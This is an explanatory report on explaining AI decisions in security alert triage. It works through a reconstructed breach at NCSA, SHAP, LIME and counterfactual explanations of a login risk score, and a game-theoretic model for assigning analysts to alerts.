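# Explaining AI decisions in cyber-breach response and causal analysis

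## What is being decided, and what counts as an explanation?

Organisations that run large computer networks use software to watch for signs of attack. This software produces far more warnings than people can investigate, so other software, much of it now built on machine learning, filters and ranks the warnings and sometimes acts on them. Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that tries to explain to people why such systems produce their outputs. In security, people also want an explanation of the incident itself: how an intruder got in, what the intruder did next, and which weakness made the intrusion possible.

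A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems and investigates alerts, the warnings that detection tools raise. Alert triage means deciding whether an alert is a real threat and how urgently to act on it. Triage is part of the wider problem of breach allocation, which has no settled technical definition but amounts to assigning limited investigation and response effort to suspected breaches, machines or defences. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which tier 1 analysts do the initial triage, tier 2 analysts investigate what tier 1 escalates, and tier 3 analysts do forensics and hunt for threats.

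### One breach, from first alert to response

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, reconstructed a breach at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a research facility at the University of Illinois. At 03:42 on 10 November 2021 an attacker connected to one of its machines, which the researchers call server D, through the database program PostgreSQL. Two minutes later the attacker downloaded three files to the server and began using it to scan for weak machines by trying to connect to many outside computers. The first alert came only after the break-in, at 03:44, because server D had contacted 250 different machines within five seconds. Another 1,100 alerts followed. At 07:11 an analyst recognised the incident and cut the server off. About an hour later, outside vendors confirmed that one of the files was malicious.

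Software had been making decisions throughout. NCSA's detection rules determine which patterns in the network logs trigger an alert, and the break-in matched none of them. The monitoring tool also merges many scanning events from one source into a single alert, which reduces the number of alerts but drops the list of machines scanned. The researchers had to recover those targets from connection logs, which the SOC keeps for only two years. When the attacker scanned at least 35 machines inside NCSA, a tool called the Black Hole Router blocked the attempts without human approval.

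Many SOCs put a risk score between the alert and the analyst: a number that orders the queue. The figures that Yang and colleagues report are enough to build a crude one. Machines on this network averaged 0.14 alerts per four-hour window, with a standard deviation of 12.65. Scoring a machine by its distance from that average gives server D

$$z = \frac{1{,}100 - 0.14}{12.65} \approx 87,$$

which would put it at the top of any queue. But that is the score at the end of the attack. At 03:44, with one alert to its name, server D would have scored 0.07 and attracted no attention at all.

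Software can also close an alert before any analyst opens it. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on triage by cooperating AI agents, describes an earlier system called AACT that imitates analysts' past actions, closing benign alerts and escalating critical ones. Newer systems use a large language model that can search the logs itself. Closing an alert is riskier than escalating it, because a closed alert may get no further review. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common designs on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario, and each missed at least 40.4% of the attack-related alerts. The paper's own design, which has a separate agent challenge each proposed verdict, missed 3.1% while sending 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two noisy kinds of website probing, so these results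 are weak evidence about quieter intrusions.

The last decision is how to respond. At NCSA a person disconnected server D, but systems now often respond without waiting for a person. According to a 2026 survey by the professional association ISACA, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*, 37% of organisations use AI to automate threat detection and response, up eight percentage points from 2025.

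### Why analysts' attention is scarce

Between December 2020 and July 2022, NCSA's network monitor raised about 25,000 alerts a day. Automatic blocking dealt with 44.9% of them, which left roughly 13,800 a day for a security operations center of nine people. If all nine had worked an eight-hour shift every day on nothing else, they would have had about 19 seconds for each alert.

Yang and colleagues found that 49% of those alerts were benign triggers, meaning that the rule matched correctly but the organisation had a legitimate reason for the activity. They don't count these as false positives, a term they reserve for harmless activity that a tool wrongly judges to be an attack. Another 27% were real attempts that failed. True attacks, meaning those that succeeded, accounted for 0.01%, or 1,114 alerts, and the server D incident would make up nearly all of those. The researchers could not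 classify the remaining 24%, which may include attacks that the SOC missed.

When true attacks are this rare, even a very good classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that one alert in 10,000 comes from a true attack, and that a model flags 99% of attack alerts and only 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 alerts, it will almost certainly flag the one from an attack, along with about 100 harmless ones. A flagged alert therefore has about a 1% chance of coming from an attack. Ndichu and colleagues trace this argument, the base-rate fallacy, to work by Stefan Axelsson about two decades ago and think it is still a main cause of alert fatigue.

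The evidence that there is also a shortage of people is less clear than the industry's long-standing complaint suggests. In *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), a survey of 16,029 practitioners by the certification body ISC2, 34% said their organisation had the right level of staffing, while 59% reported critical or significant skills gaps. ISC2 has stopped estimating a workforce gap because respondents now rank a lack of skills above a lack of people. Employers do not appear desperate to hire, either. Help Net Security's *The cyber talent shortage?* (2026) puts US cybersecurity job postings for January to September 26.4% below the same months of 2025, although 2025 was an unusually strong year and the drop from 2024 is only about 4%. SOCs may still have too few analysts. A third of ISC2's respondents said their organisations lacked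 the budget to staff their teams adequately, and 56% of the Europeans in ISACA's survey called their teams understaffed. SOCs are short of funded, skilled analyst time, and better recruitment alone would not enable nine people to handle 13,800 alerts a day.

### Three questions that begin with "why"

Someone who asks for an explanation of an alert may want to know why the software produced it, why the event behind it happened, or why the response was right. People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to all three. The answers can differ widely, as comparing server D with a second scan shows. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) describes alerts at a European SOC that fired when an internal machine began probing others on the network. The machine was a vulnerability scanner, which looks for weaknesses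 so that the organisation can fix them, and it was running on schedule.

| Question | Server D | The scheduled scan |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the software raise the alert? | One machine contacted 250 others within five seconds | One machine probed others in a pattern typical of scanning |
| Why did the event happen? | An attacker had got in through a database account with no password | The organisation's own scanner was doing its job |
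| Why was the response right? | The server was scanning and guessing passwords on other people's machines, so leaving it connected risked more harm than cutting it off | The asset database identified the machine as the scanner, so the SOC could safely close the alert |

The first row is nearly the same for both. Even a perfect explanation of the detection rule would not let an analyst tell a breach from routine maintenance, because the rule doesn't measure what distinguishes them.

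A justification for the response has to rest on what the analyst could know at the time and on the harm that a mistake in either direction would do, so the cause of the event doesn't settle whether the response was right. When the analyst disconnected server D at 07:11, nobody had yet confirmed that the downloaded files were malicious, and nobody took a snapshot of the server for forensic analysis until 23 December. The decision was sound by this standard, and would have been even if the files had turned out to be harmless.

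People confuse these questions under working conditions too. Moosmann and colleagues gave 12 full-time analysts six real cases from their own SOC and asked them to classify each as a true or false alarm and explain why. The analysts classified 60 of the 72 correctly but gave a valid explanation for only 22 of those 60. In a case involving permitted developer traffic, 11 of the 12 classified it correctly, but only one gave a valid explanation. Some analysts copied out the alert's name or the tool's output, which repeats the software's conclusion without giving a reason to believe it. The study covered one SOC and allowed about five minutes per case, and the researchers acknowledge that some participants may have known the reason but worded it badly. Still, a record of correct decisions is poor evidence that anyone understood the incidents.

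### Kinds of explanation

Some models can be understood by reading them. The rule that caught server D is an example, since anybody can see that it counts the machines contacted within a span of time. A large neural network cannot be read this way, so its users depend on explanations produced afterwards by a separate method that analyses the trained model. Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the model's inputs, are a common example. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (D'Almeida e Mendes and Rios, 2023) calls the two approaches intrinsic and post hoc. It also distinguishes local explanations, which concern a single output, from global ones, which concern the whole model's behaviour. For example, "This server scored high because it contacted 250 machines in five seconds" is a local explanation, while "The model gives most weight to the number of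 machines contacted" is a global one. A global explanation may be true of the model but irrelevant to the alert an analyst is looking at.

An explanation added afterwards can be wrong about the model, so its faithfulness matters, meaning how far it reflects what produced the output. D'Almeida e Mendes and Rios list a related property, fidelity, among those a good explanation should have. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose a tool had told the NCSA analyst that the 03:44 alert fired because server D had downloaded a malicious file. The analyst would probably have believed it, and server D had just downloaded one. But the rule counts connections, not files, so the explanation would have been plausible but unfaithful. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. If a model had learned to score alerts by the hour of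 the day, a faithful explanation would sound absurd, but the analyst would learn something important about the model from it.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Faithfulness concerns the model, but explaining an event in the world requires causal claims. These claims come in three strengths, which the passwordless account on server D can illustrate.

- An association is a pattern in what people observe: attackers may break into servers with a passwordless account more often than into other servers.
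- An intervention sets a variable from outside, written do(X = x), and the question is what follows: how often would break-ins occur if the SOC forced a password onto every account?
- A counterfactual concerns one case that has already happened: given that the attacker did get into server D, would the attacker have got in that night if the account had had a password?

The association can be a misleading guide to the effect of intervening. Administrators who leave passwords blank may also neglect updates, in which case requiring them to set passwords would prevent fewer break-ins than the raw comparison suggests. Yang and colleagues faced the same problem with NCSA's own history. They found that the number of successful attacks changed after the SOC upgraded its defences in 2010 and 2011, but they claim only a correlation. The upgrade combined better logging, new staff and two-factor authentication,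 and attackers' habits may have shifted over the same years.

The word "counterfactual" has a second use that can mislead. In explainable AI, a counterfactual explanation is a statement of what would have to differ for the model's decision to change. For example, the 03:44 alert would not have fired if the attacker had scanned slowly enough. This is true of the rule, but acting on it would help only the attacker, who would still have had control of server D.

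### Who needs an explanation

The analyst on shift needs to confirm or dismiss an alert quickly, and a local explanation helps if it points to evidence the analyst can check. Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure*, consider the time saved extremely valuable. They add that knowing how an intruder got in and moved through a network lets defenders block re-entry. That knowledge matters most to the incident commander, who directs the response to a serious incident and decides which machines to isolate and which routes to close. For server D, the commander needed to know about the open database and the missing password, and had little further use for the 250 connections.

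An auditor later asks whether the SOC followed its own rules and whether its tools worked as claimed. Answering this requires a record made at the time, including why a person or a tool closed particular alerts, and often a global explanation of the model. The affected customer wants to know what happened, whether to change passwords or warn others, and whether the organisation was at fault. Moosmann and colleagues note that SOC analysts have to justify wrong decisions, particularly to customers. Customers usually cannot inspect the logs, so they are the least able of these readers to tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one.

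The same text will rarely serve all four. *On the Importance of Domain-specific Explanations in AI-based Cybersecurity Systems* (Paredes, Teze and colleagues, 2021) argues that security explanations must suit readers from novice to expert. They must also reflect uncertainty and the passage of time, since a correct explanation may soon be out of date. At 03:44, the honest explanation was that server D was scanning other machines for an unknown reason. By the end of the investigation, the explanation centred on a password.

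Auditors and the managers who approve these tools also want assurance, which is broader than the reasons for any one alert. Assurance is justified confidence that a system is acceptable for a stated use. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, meant to justify that confidence. An explanation can be part of that evidence.

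## How can the risk score of a single security alert be explained?

Consider a SOC that scores every login from 0 to 100 and raises an alarm at 50 or above. Its model uses two features, meaning measured properties of the login: whether it came from a foreign country, and whether the user's device was new to the organisation. The scores are:

| | Known device | New device |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic login | 10 | 20 |
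| Foreign login | 30 | 90 |

An analyst who receives an alert with a score of 90 can read the reason from this table. The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) observe in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. But detectors usually measure dozens of features. With 34 features, the table would have about 17 billion entries, even if each feature were only a yes or no. Explanation methods replace the table with something shorter, and they differ in what they leave out.

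### Dividing the score among the features

Lundberg and Lee's SHAP is a feature attribution method. It takes the model, the alert and a baseline of one or more ordinary cases to compare the alert with, and returns a number for each feature, in points of score. Each number is a Shapley value, which is used in game theory to divide a joint gain among the players who produced it.

Let N be the set of all n features, and let v(S) be the score when only the features in the set S are present. The share of feature i is

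$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in square brackets is the rise in the score when feature i is added to the features in S. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly those features come before i. The share is therefore the average rise in the score from adding feature i, taken over all possible orders of the features.

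Two features can arrive in only two orders. If the foreign login comes first, it raises the score from 10 to 30, and the new device then raises it from 30 to 90. If the new device comes first, it raises the score from 10 to 20, and the foreign login adds the other 70. So

$$\phi_{\text{foreign}}=\tfrac12(30-10)+\tfrac12(90-20)=45,$$
$$\phi_{\text{device}}=\tfrac12(20-10)+\tfrac12(90-30)=35.$$

The shares add up to 80, the whole rise from 10 to 90. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They show that Shapley values are the only additive shares with this property and two others: an absent feature gets no credit, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features.

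Even with these good properties, the division of credit may not tell the analyst what they wanted to know. A foreign login alone adds 20 points and a new device alone adds 10. The remaining 50 points appear only when the two occur together, and the formula splits them evenly. An analyst who sees only "45 and 35" cannot distinguish this model from one that adds 45 points for any foreign login and 35 for any new device. Under that simpler model, a foreign login on a known device would score 55 and set off the alarm, rather than scoring 30 as it does here.

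Calculating SHAP values exactly requires the model's score for every subset of features, so software usually estimates them from a sample of subsets or uses faster algorithms for particular kinds of model, such as decision trees. The values describe the model, and *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) cautions that they do not by themselves establish causation.

### Fitting a simple model around one alert

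*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, to explain any classifier without access to its internals. LIME makes many altered copies of the alert, gets the model's score for each, and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original by a chosen measure. It then fits a simple linear formula to the weighted scores and reports the formula's coefficient for each feature, up to a chosen number of features.

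For the login, suppose LIME samples all four combinations equally often and halves a copy's weight for each feature removed. The fitted formula then gives about 53 points to the foreign login and 43 to the new device. These add up to more than the actual rise of 80 because LIME doesn't require them to match it. The formula also scores the alert at 84 instead of 90, and an ordinary login at −12.

The numbers depend heavily on the weighting, even though the model stays the same. If every copy counts equally, the fit gives 45 and 35. If distant copies count for almost nothing, the results approach 70 and 60, the amounts by which the score would fall if either feature alone were removed from the actual alert. Lundberg and Lee proved that one particular weighting always gives the Shapley values, so SHAP and LIME are closely related. They criticise LIME's usual weights as a rule of thumb.

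Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear formula may fit badly if the model is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained. They suggest measuring the fit and showing the result to the user. This would help in security, where combinations of ordinary events are often what matters.

LIME is more reliable for finding faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation for one post showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. Someone checking an intrusion detector can use LIME to look for similar accidental patterns in its training data, and it hardly matters then whether a suspicious feature's share is 45 or 53.

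### Finding what would cancel the alarm

A counterfactual explanation of the login is that the score would have been 30 if the device had been known, and 20 if the login had been domestic. Both scores are below the threshold of 50, so either change alone would have prevented the alarm. The Shapley shares don't show this. Someone who subtracts the new device's 35 points from the score of 90 gets 55 and wrongly concludes that the alarm would have gone off even with a known device.

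Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, set out a general way of finding such statements. The inputs are the original case x, the model f, a target score y′ and a measure d of the distance between two cases. The search looks for an altered case x′ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x').$$

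The first term penalises distance from the target score, and the second penalises distance from the original case. In practice, the software raises λ step by step until the altered case scores close enough to the target. It then outputs the altered case or just a list of its differences from the original.

The choice of distance can change the answer. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades and looked for changes that would bring a prediction to the average. One student had a previous grade average of 3.7 and an entrance test score of 48. With ordinary squared distance, one version of the search lowered the grade average to −1.6, which is impossible. With a distance that sums the absolute changes, each scaled by how much the feature normally varies, the search left the grade average unchanged and lowered the test score to 32.4. Since several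 answers may be valid, they recommend offering more than one. In the login example, an analyst told only about the device would not learn that the country mattered just as much to the alarm.

Counterfactual explanations are harder to find for network traffic. *Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection* (Galwaduge and Samarabandu, 2025) compared several methods on 1,000 attack records from each of three public datasets. The method of Wachter and colleagues almost never found an altered version of a record that the detector would classify as benign. DiCE, which alters features at random, succeeded on 99% of UNSW-NB15 records, but it changed 33 of the 34 features on average. On CIC-IDS-2017, it always succeeded and changed fewer than four of 49 features.

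Galwaduge and Samarabandu also built their own method, which removes noise in steps to generate realistic records. Its faster version succeeded at least 99% of the time and took between half a second and two seconds. However, it changed about 18 of 34 features on one dataset, 16 of 32 on another and 31 of 49 on the third, far too many for an analyst to take in. Some of the records also describe impossible traffic. Of the five printed for one attack, two have one outgoing packet, a maximum packet length of zero and a total length of 77,926 bytes. The detector would classify these two records as benign, but an analyst could not use them.

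### Models that people can read directly

Some scoring models need no separate explanation. Take a decision tree for ranking vulnerabilities, the weaknesses in software or settings that an attacker could use. An organisation might write one like this:

1. Are attackers already exploiting this weakness? If not, fix it at the next routine update.
2. If they are, can they reach the affected machine from the internet? If not, fix it within a week.
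3. If they can, does the machine support an essential service? If so, fix it today. Otherwise, fix it within two days.

A decision tree takes a record about one weakness on one machine, follows the branches that match it, and outputs a deadline and the path that led to it. "Fix it today, because attackers are exploiting it, the machine faces the internet and payroll runs on it" is a faithful explanation because those three answers fully determine the deadline. Counterfactuals are also easy to find. For example, taking the machine off the internet would extend the deadline to a week.

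A readable model can still be bad. Somebody chose those deadlines, and the tree doesn't include the reasons for them. If the inventory wrongly lists the payroll server as a test machine, the tree will give a clear explanation for the wrong deadline. Readers can at least see what to object to, which is much harder with a neural network.

Alshudukhi, Ali and colleagues (2025) note in *Next-Generation Lightweight Explainable AI for Cybersecurity* that large trees become hard to interpret, that fixed rules lack flexibility, and that simple models may miss threats that complex ones detect. A tree with ten levels of tests can have 1,024 endpoints, which is hard for an auditor to review in full, but an analyst could still follow a single decision because each path has only ten tests. Before choosing a less readable model, a SOC can use its own past alerts to measure how much accuracy it would lose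 with a simpler one.

### Why the shares change when the model does not

The shares of 45 and 35 depend on the baseline, which here is a domestic login on a known device. If the account belongs to a consultant who always works abroad, her usual login is foreign and on a known device, so her baseline score is 30. Against that baseline, the foreign login gets no credit and the new device gets all 60 points of the rise. Both explanations are correct, but they compare this login with different things: a typical employee's login and the consultant's own. An analyst deciding whether to call her would probably prefer the second comparison. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the baselines in common use, including one in which every feature is zero. In network data, that could mean a connection with no duration and no packets, which is an odd baseline for explaining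 an attack.

Correlated features cause a subtler problem, because the shares depend on how the calculation treats an absent feature. Suppose that staff who travel abroad always take a loan laptop, so foreign logins and new devices nearly always occur together. One approach replaces the absent feature with its ordinary value and gives 45 and 35 as before, but it relies on the model's score for foreign logins on known devices, which hardly ever happen. The other approach averages the model's scores over real logins that share the features still present. Either feature alone then gives a score near 90, and the shares become 40 and 40 if such logins are rare enough for the average score to stay near 10. This approach can also assign a share to a feature that the model doesn't use, because that feature tends to accompany one that the model does use. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two approaches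 agree only when the features are independent.

Features in security data are often correlated. *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection* (2024) found that 15 of the 91 features in a dataset from a 5G mobile network had a correlation of at least 0.95 with another feature.

The choice of method matters too, as LIME's weights showed. Sarpong and Commey cite a mathematical result by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can satisfy even a small set of reasonable requirements at once, so better software will not remove every disagreement. People who publish attributions can state which baseline they used and how they treated absent features, and Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for doing so.

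### How far explanations disagree on security data

The cleanest way to test whether explanation methods agree is to apply two of them to the same model. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues did this in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), using a neural network trained on NSL-KDD, an old but widely used intrusion dataset. The rank correlation between the LIME and SHAP feature rankings was −0.137, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. They also compared 66 pairs of model-method combinations on each of four datasets, and the average correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.31. These averages somewhat exaggerate the disagreement between methods, because many of the pairs involve different models, which may really rely on different features.

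*Extending XReason* (2025) compared SHAP and LIME with formal explanations, which use logic to find a minimal set of features responsible for a prediction. On the CICIDS-2017 dataset, the average rank correlation with the formal explanations was 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME. The low correlation doesn't prove that SHAP computed its shares wrongly, because SHAP divides credit among features while a formal explanation finds a minimal set. The paper nevertheless treats the formal explanations as correct and the others as inferior.

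Random sampling is another source of variation. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019) ran several explanation methods repeatedly on the same inputs to four security systems. For methods that alter the input, such as LIME, on average at most half of the top features stayed the same between runs. A developer can make the results repeatable by fixing the random seed, but this only hides the instability.

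Even good repeatability can be an artefact. El-Mahmoud and colleagues noticed that standard methods often test the model on traffic that breaks the rules of network protocols, for instance by setting one protocol's flags on a connection that uses another. They wrote a version of LIME that obeys these rules. Ordinary LIME returned the same top features on every run in six of their 12 combinations of model and dataset, but in those six, the new version's overlap between runs averaged only 0.575. They changed the sampling and the rule-checking together, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

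There is some evidence that feature rankings are stable. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared SHAP rankings across five splits of the data and found average correlations of 0.94, 0.91 and 0.84 on three datasets. These rankings are global and do not explain single alerts. Within a small group of related features, the correlations fell to between 0.57 and 0.66, as features carrying similar information swapped places. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports that LIME and SHAP agreed on the top three features in 91.4% of 500 cases. The same passage describes SHAP's tree-based explainer as incompatible with the model used in those cases, so it is unclear what the comparison measured.

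Most of this research uses public benchmark datasets. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 60 days of alerts from the SOC at Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia. The researchers trained a neural network to separate important alerts from irrelevant ones, then explained 2,000 of its decisions with LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline to the alert. DeepLIFT traces the difference between the model's output and a reference output back through the network.

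| Method | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Change after small changes to the input (lower is better) | Match with five features named by analysts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 0.001 | 0.68 |

The faithfulness test replaces features with baseline values and checks whether the score changes as much as the explanation implies. DeepLIFT scores clearly highest here, but the result does not hold on other data. In a similar test by El-Mahmoud and colleagues, averaged over four datasets with a neural network, SHAP came first with 0.63 and DeepLIFT third with 0.51. Such tests also depend on the replacement values, so they have the same baseline problem they are supposed to check.

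Kalakoti and colleagues regard the last column as strong agreement with the analysts, though for SHAP it amounts to agreement on between two and three of the five features. More importantly, the column measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) has the same weakness where it counts an explanation as correct if it fits the known mechanics of an attack. Its other finding, that SHAP's explanations varied more within one type of attack than those of a logic-based method, is easier to interpret.

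On this evidence, an analyst can use the largest shares as a guide to what to check, but shouldn't rely on their exact order. The analyst can test a feature's influence by changing only that feature to a realistic value and scoring the alert again. Computing time is a minor obstacle. The rule-obeying LIME took about 1.7 seconds per explanation, so explaining the roughly 13,800 alerts left for NCSA's analysts each day would take about six and a half hours on comparable hardware. Attackers can distort an attribution while barely changing the score, as Sarpong and Commey note, so an analyst should never close an alert based on its explanation alone.

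### Linking the score to assets, attack stages and past incidents

Even if the shares were perfectly stable, the analyst would still have to do most of the investigation, because "foreign login 45, new device 35" omits whose account it is, what the account can reach and whether its owner is travelling. A domain-specific explanation supplies such facts by linking the score to assets (the machines, accounts and data at risk), attack stages (such as gaining entry or moving between machines) and past incidents. For the login, it might read: "This account can change payroll records. A foreign login from an unknown device fits the entry stage of an attack with a stolen password. The same address appeared in an incident in March. No travel is on record as of 09:00."

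The argument for such explanations is based on what analysts have to decide. An entry in the asset database resolved the alert about the scheduled vulnerability scan, and no attribution would have included that entry.

Paredes and colleagues developed the case for domain-specific explanations into five requirements and a design. Explanations should suit their readers, reflect time, reflect uncertainty, and account for both what is abnormal for the system in question and contradictions in the data. They checked 17 existing methods, including SHAP and LIME, and found that ten dealt with uncertainty in some way but none met any of the other four requirements. They scored the methods themselves against their own requirements, but the gap is plausible because SHAP and LIME are general-purpose methods with no information about a network beyond the features they receive.

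Their architecture has six parts:

- **Data services** supply outside information, such as public catalogues of vulnerabilities and attack techniques.
- **A data ingestion module** cleans this material, reconciles its formats and deals with gaps and contradictions.
- **Sub-symbolic services** are trained models, each with a narrow task. The login model would be one.
- **Symbolic reasoning** applies written rules to the models' outputs and the other data. It also holds descriptions of normal and abnormal situations.
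- **An explanations module** assembles an account from the rules that applied and from the models' results.
- **A human in the loop** asks questions, requests explanations and rates them, and the system uses the ratings to improve.

In the login case, a trained model would produce the score of 90. A rule might then flag a possible account takeover if the score is above 50, the account has access to payroll and no travel is on record. The explanation would list those conditions and the facts that met them. An analyst could follow this last step exactly because it uses written rules. Explaining the model's score of 90 would still require SHAP, LIME or a counterfactual, with all the difficulties above.

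Paredes and colleagues offered this design as a roadmap. It generalises their earlier system for detecting malicious behaviour on social platforms, to which they had not yet added explanations, so it is not evidence that analysts would work better with such a design. It would also depend on records that somebody has to maintain, because an out-of-date travel calendar could make an innocent login look suspicious.

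The added context also makes it easier to mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one. In the example, the payroll access and the incident in March are good reasons to investigate, but the login model used neither, so its score would still have been 90 without them. Showing everything together can lead the analyst to believe that the score already accounts for the incident, and perhaps to count the same evidence twice. The display should list the factors that produced the score separately from other information the SOC has about the account.

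## How does software allocate analysts to possible breaches, and how can the allocation be explained?

Whether anyone investigates a login with a score of 90 depends on what other alerts are waiting and which analysts are free, so explaining the score is not enough to explain that decision. The usual rule is to investigate the highest-scoring alerts first. This rule is easy to understand. For example, an alert may be left uninvestigated because it ranked eleventh and the analysts had time for only ten. But if a SOC never gets to alerts from low-value machines, an attacker who works this out can stay on those machines indefinitely.

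Researchers had faced the same problem in physical security, where they built software to randomise police patrols at Los Angeles airport. Schlenker, Xu and colleagues applied similar ideas to alerts in *Don't Bury your Head in Warnings* (2017). Their software sets the probability that each alert is assigned to an analyst, then selects alerts at random according to those probabilities. This makes the SOC's choices harder to predict but also harder to explain, because telling someone whose breach went unnoticed that a different alert was picked at random is a poor explanation.

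### The allocation game

Schlenker and colleagues consulted experts from the US Air Force, whose networks raise millions of alerts a day. Automatic screening removes most of them but leaves thousands for a limited team of analysts. The researchers model the problem as a game in which a defender chooses a policy for assigning alerts to analysts, and an attacker who knows the policy then picks the most damaging attack. The game is zero-sum, which means the attacker gains whatever the defender loses.

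The model needs the following inputs:

- An alert category c combines a system k, such as a server or a whole network, with a severity a, such as high or low. Each category has about N_c alerts per period. They look alike, so the defender checks each of them with the same probability.
- An attack method m raises an alert of severity a with probability β. In the researchers' example, a denial-of-service attack raises a high-severity alert 80% of the time, a medium one 15% of the time and a low one 5% of the time.
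- Analyst r needs a fraction T of the period to resolve an alert of severity a. The analyst's skill E is in effect the chance of recognising method m when checking the right alert.
- The defender's payoff is U^d if an analyst detects the attack and U^u if nobody does.

The policy is a table of numbers n, where n_{c,r} is the average number of alerts in category c that analyst r checks per period. The probability of detecting method m through an alert in category c is

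$$x_{c,m}=\sum_{r}E^r_m\,\frac{n_{c,r}}{N_c},$$

and the defender's expected payoff when the attacker uses method m against system k is

$$U_{k,m}=\sum_a \beta^m_a\bigl[x_{c,m}U^d_c+(1-x_{c,m})U^u_c\bigr],\qquad c=(k,a).$$

The defender wants the attacker's best option to do as little damage as possible. That gives a linear program, a problem in which both the goal and the constraints are weighted sums:

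$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{n,v}\quad & v\\
\text{subject to}\quad & v\le U_{k,m} &&\text{for every system and method},\\
& \textstyle\sum_a\sum_{c\in C_a}T^r_a\,n_{c,r}\le 1 &&\text{for every analyst},\\
& \textstyle\sum_r n_{c,r}\le N_c,\quad n_{c,r}\ge 0 &&\text{for every category}.
\end{aligned}$$

Here C_a is the set of categories with severity a. The first constraint makes v the payoff under the worst attack. The second limits each analyst's work to what fits in the period, and the third prevents the software from assigning more alerts than exist.

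### A case with two systems

Suppose headquarters and a branch office each raise four alerts per shift, and the only analyst has time to check two. An undetected attack causes a loss of 6 at headquarters and 4 at the branch. A detected attack causes no loss, and the analyst always recognises an attack when checking its alert.

Let x be the probability of checking each headquarters alert and y the probability of checking each branch alert. Because the analyst's time is limited, 4x + 4y ≤ 2. The average loss is 6(1 − x) from an attack on headquarters and 4(1 − y) from an attack on the branch.

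| Policy | Loss if the attacker picks headquarters | Loss if the attacker picks the branch | Loss against the better attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two headquarters alerts | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| One alert from each | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Two branch alerts | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Best random mixture | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The defender does best by making the two targets equally attractive to the attacker. Setting 6(1 − x) equal to 4(1 − y) and using all the analyst's time gives x = 0.4 and y = 0.1, with a loss of 3.6 wherever the attacker goes. If the analyst checked only headquarters, where a breach causes the larger loss, the attacker would go to the branch and cause a loss of 4.

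On average, the analyst should therefore check 1.6 headquarters alerts and 0.4 branch alerts per shift. The SOC can do this by drawing lots, so that the analyst checks two headquarters alerts in 60% of shifts and one alert from each system in the other 40%. A second draw decides which of the four alerts at each system to check.

In simulations with 20 systems, ten analysts and four alert types, *Don't Bury your Head in Warnings* reports an average loss of 7.52 for its randomised policy, compared with 9.09 for taking the highest-priority alerts first and 9.65 for assigning alerts purely at random. These averages come from 30 randomly generated games in which an undetected attack caused a loss of between 1 and 10. The simulated attacker always knew the policy and made the best reply to it, which is the opponent the method is designed for. Many real attackers know less or barely choose their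 targets, so the advantage over taking the highest-priority alerts first could be smaller in practice.

### When the plan calls for two and a half alerts

The linear program can return an average number of alerts per analyst that no mixture of whole-number assignments can produce. Schlenker and colleagues describe an analyst who needs 0.4 of a period for each alert of a certain type. The program may assign this analyst 2.5 alerts, which would fill the period exactly (2.5 × 0.4 = 1). But the analyst can finish at most two in a period, and no mixture of zeros, ones and twos averages 2.5.

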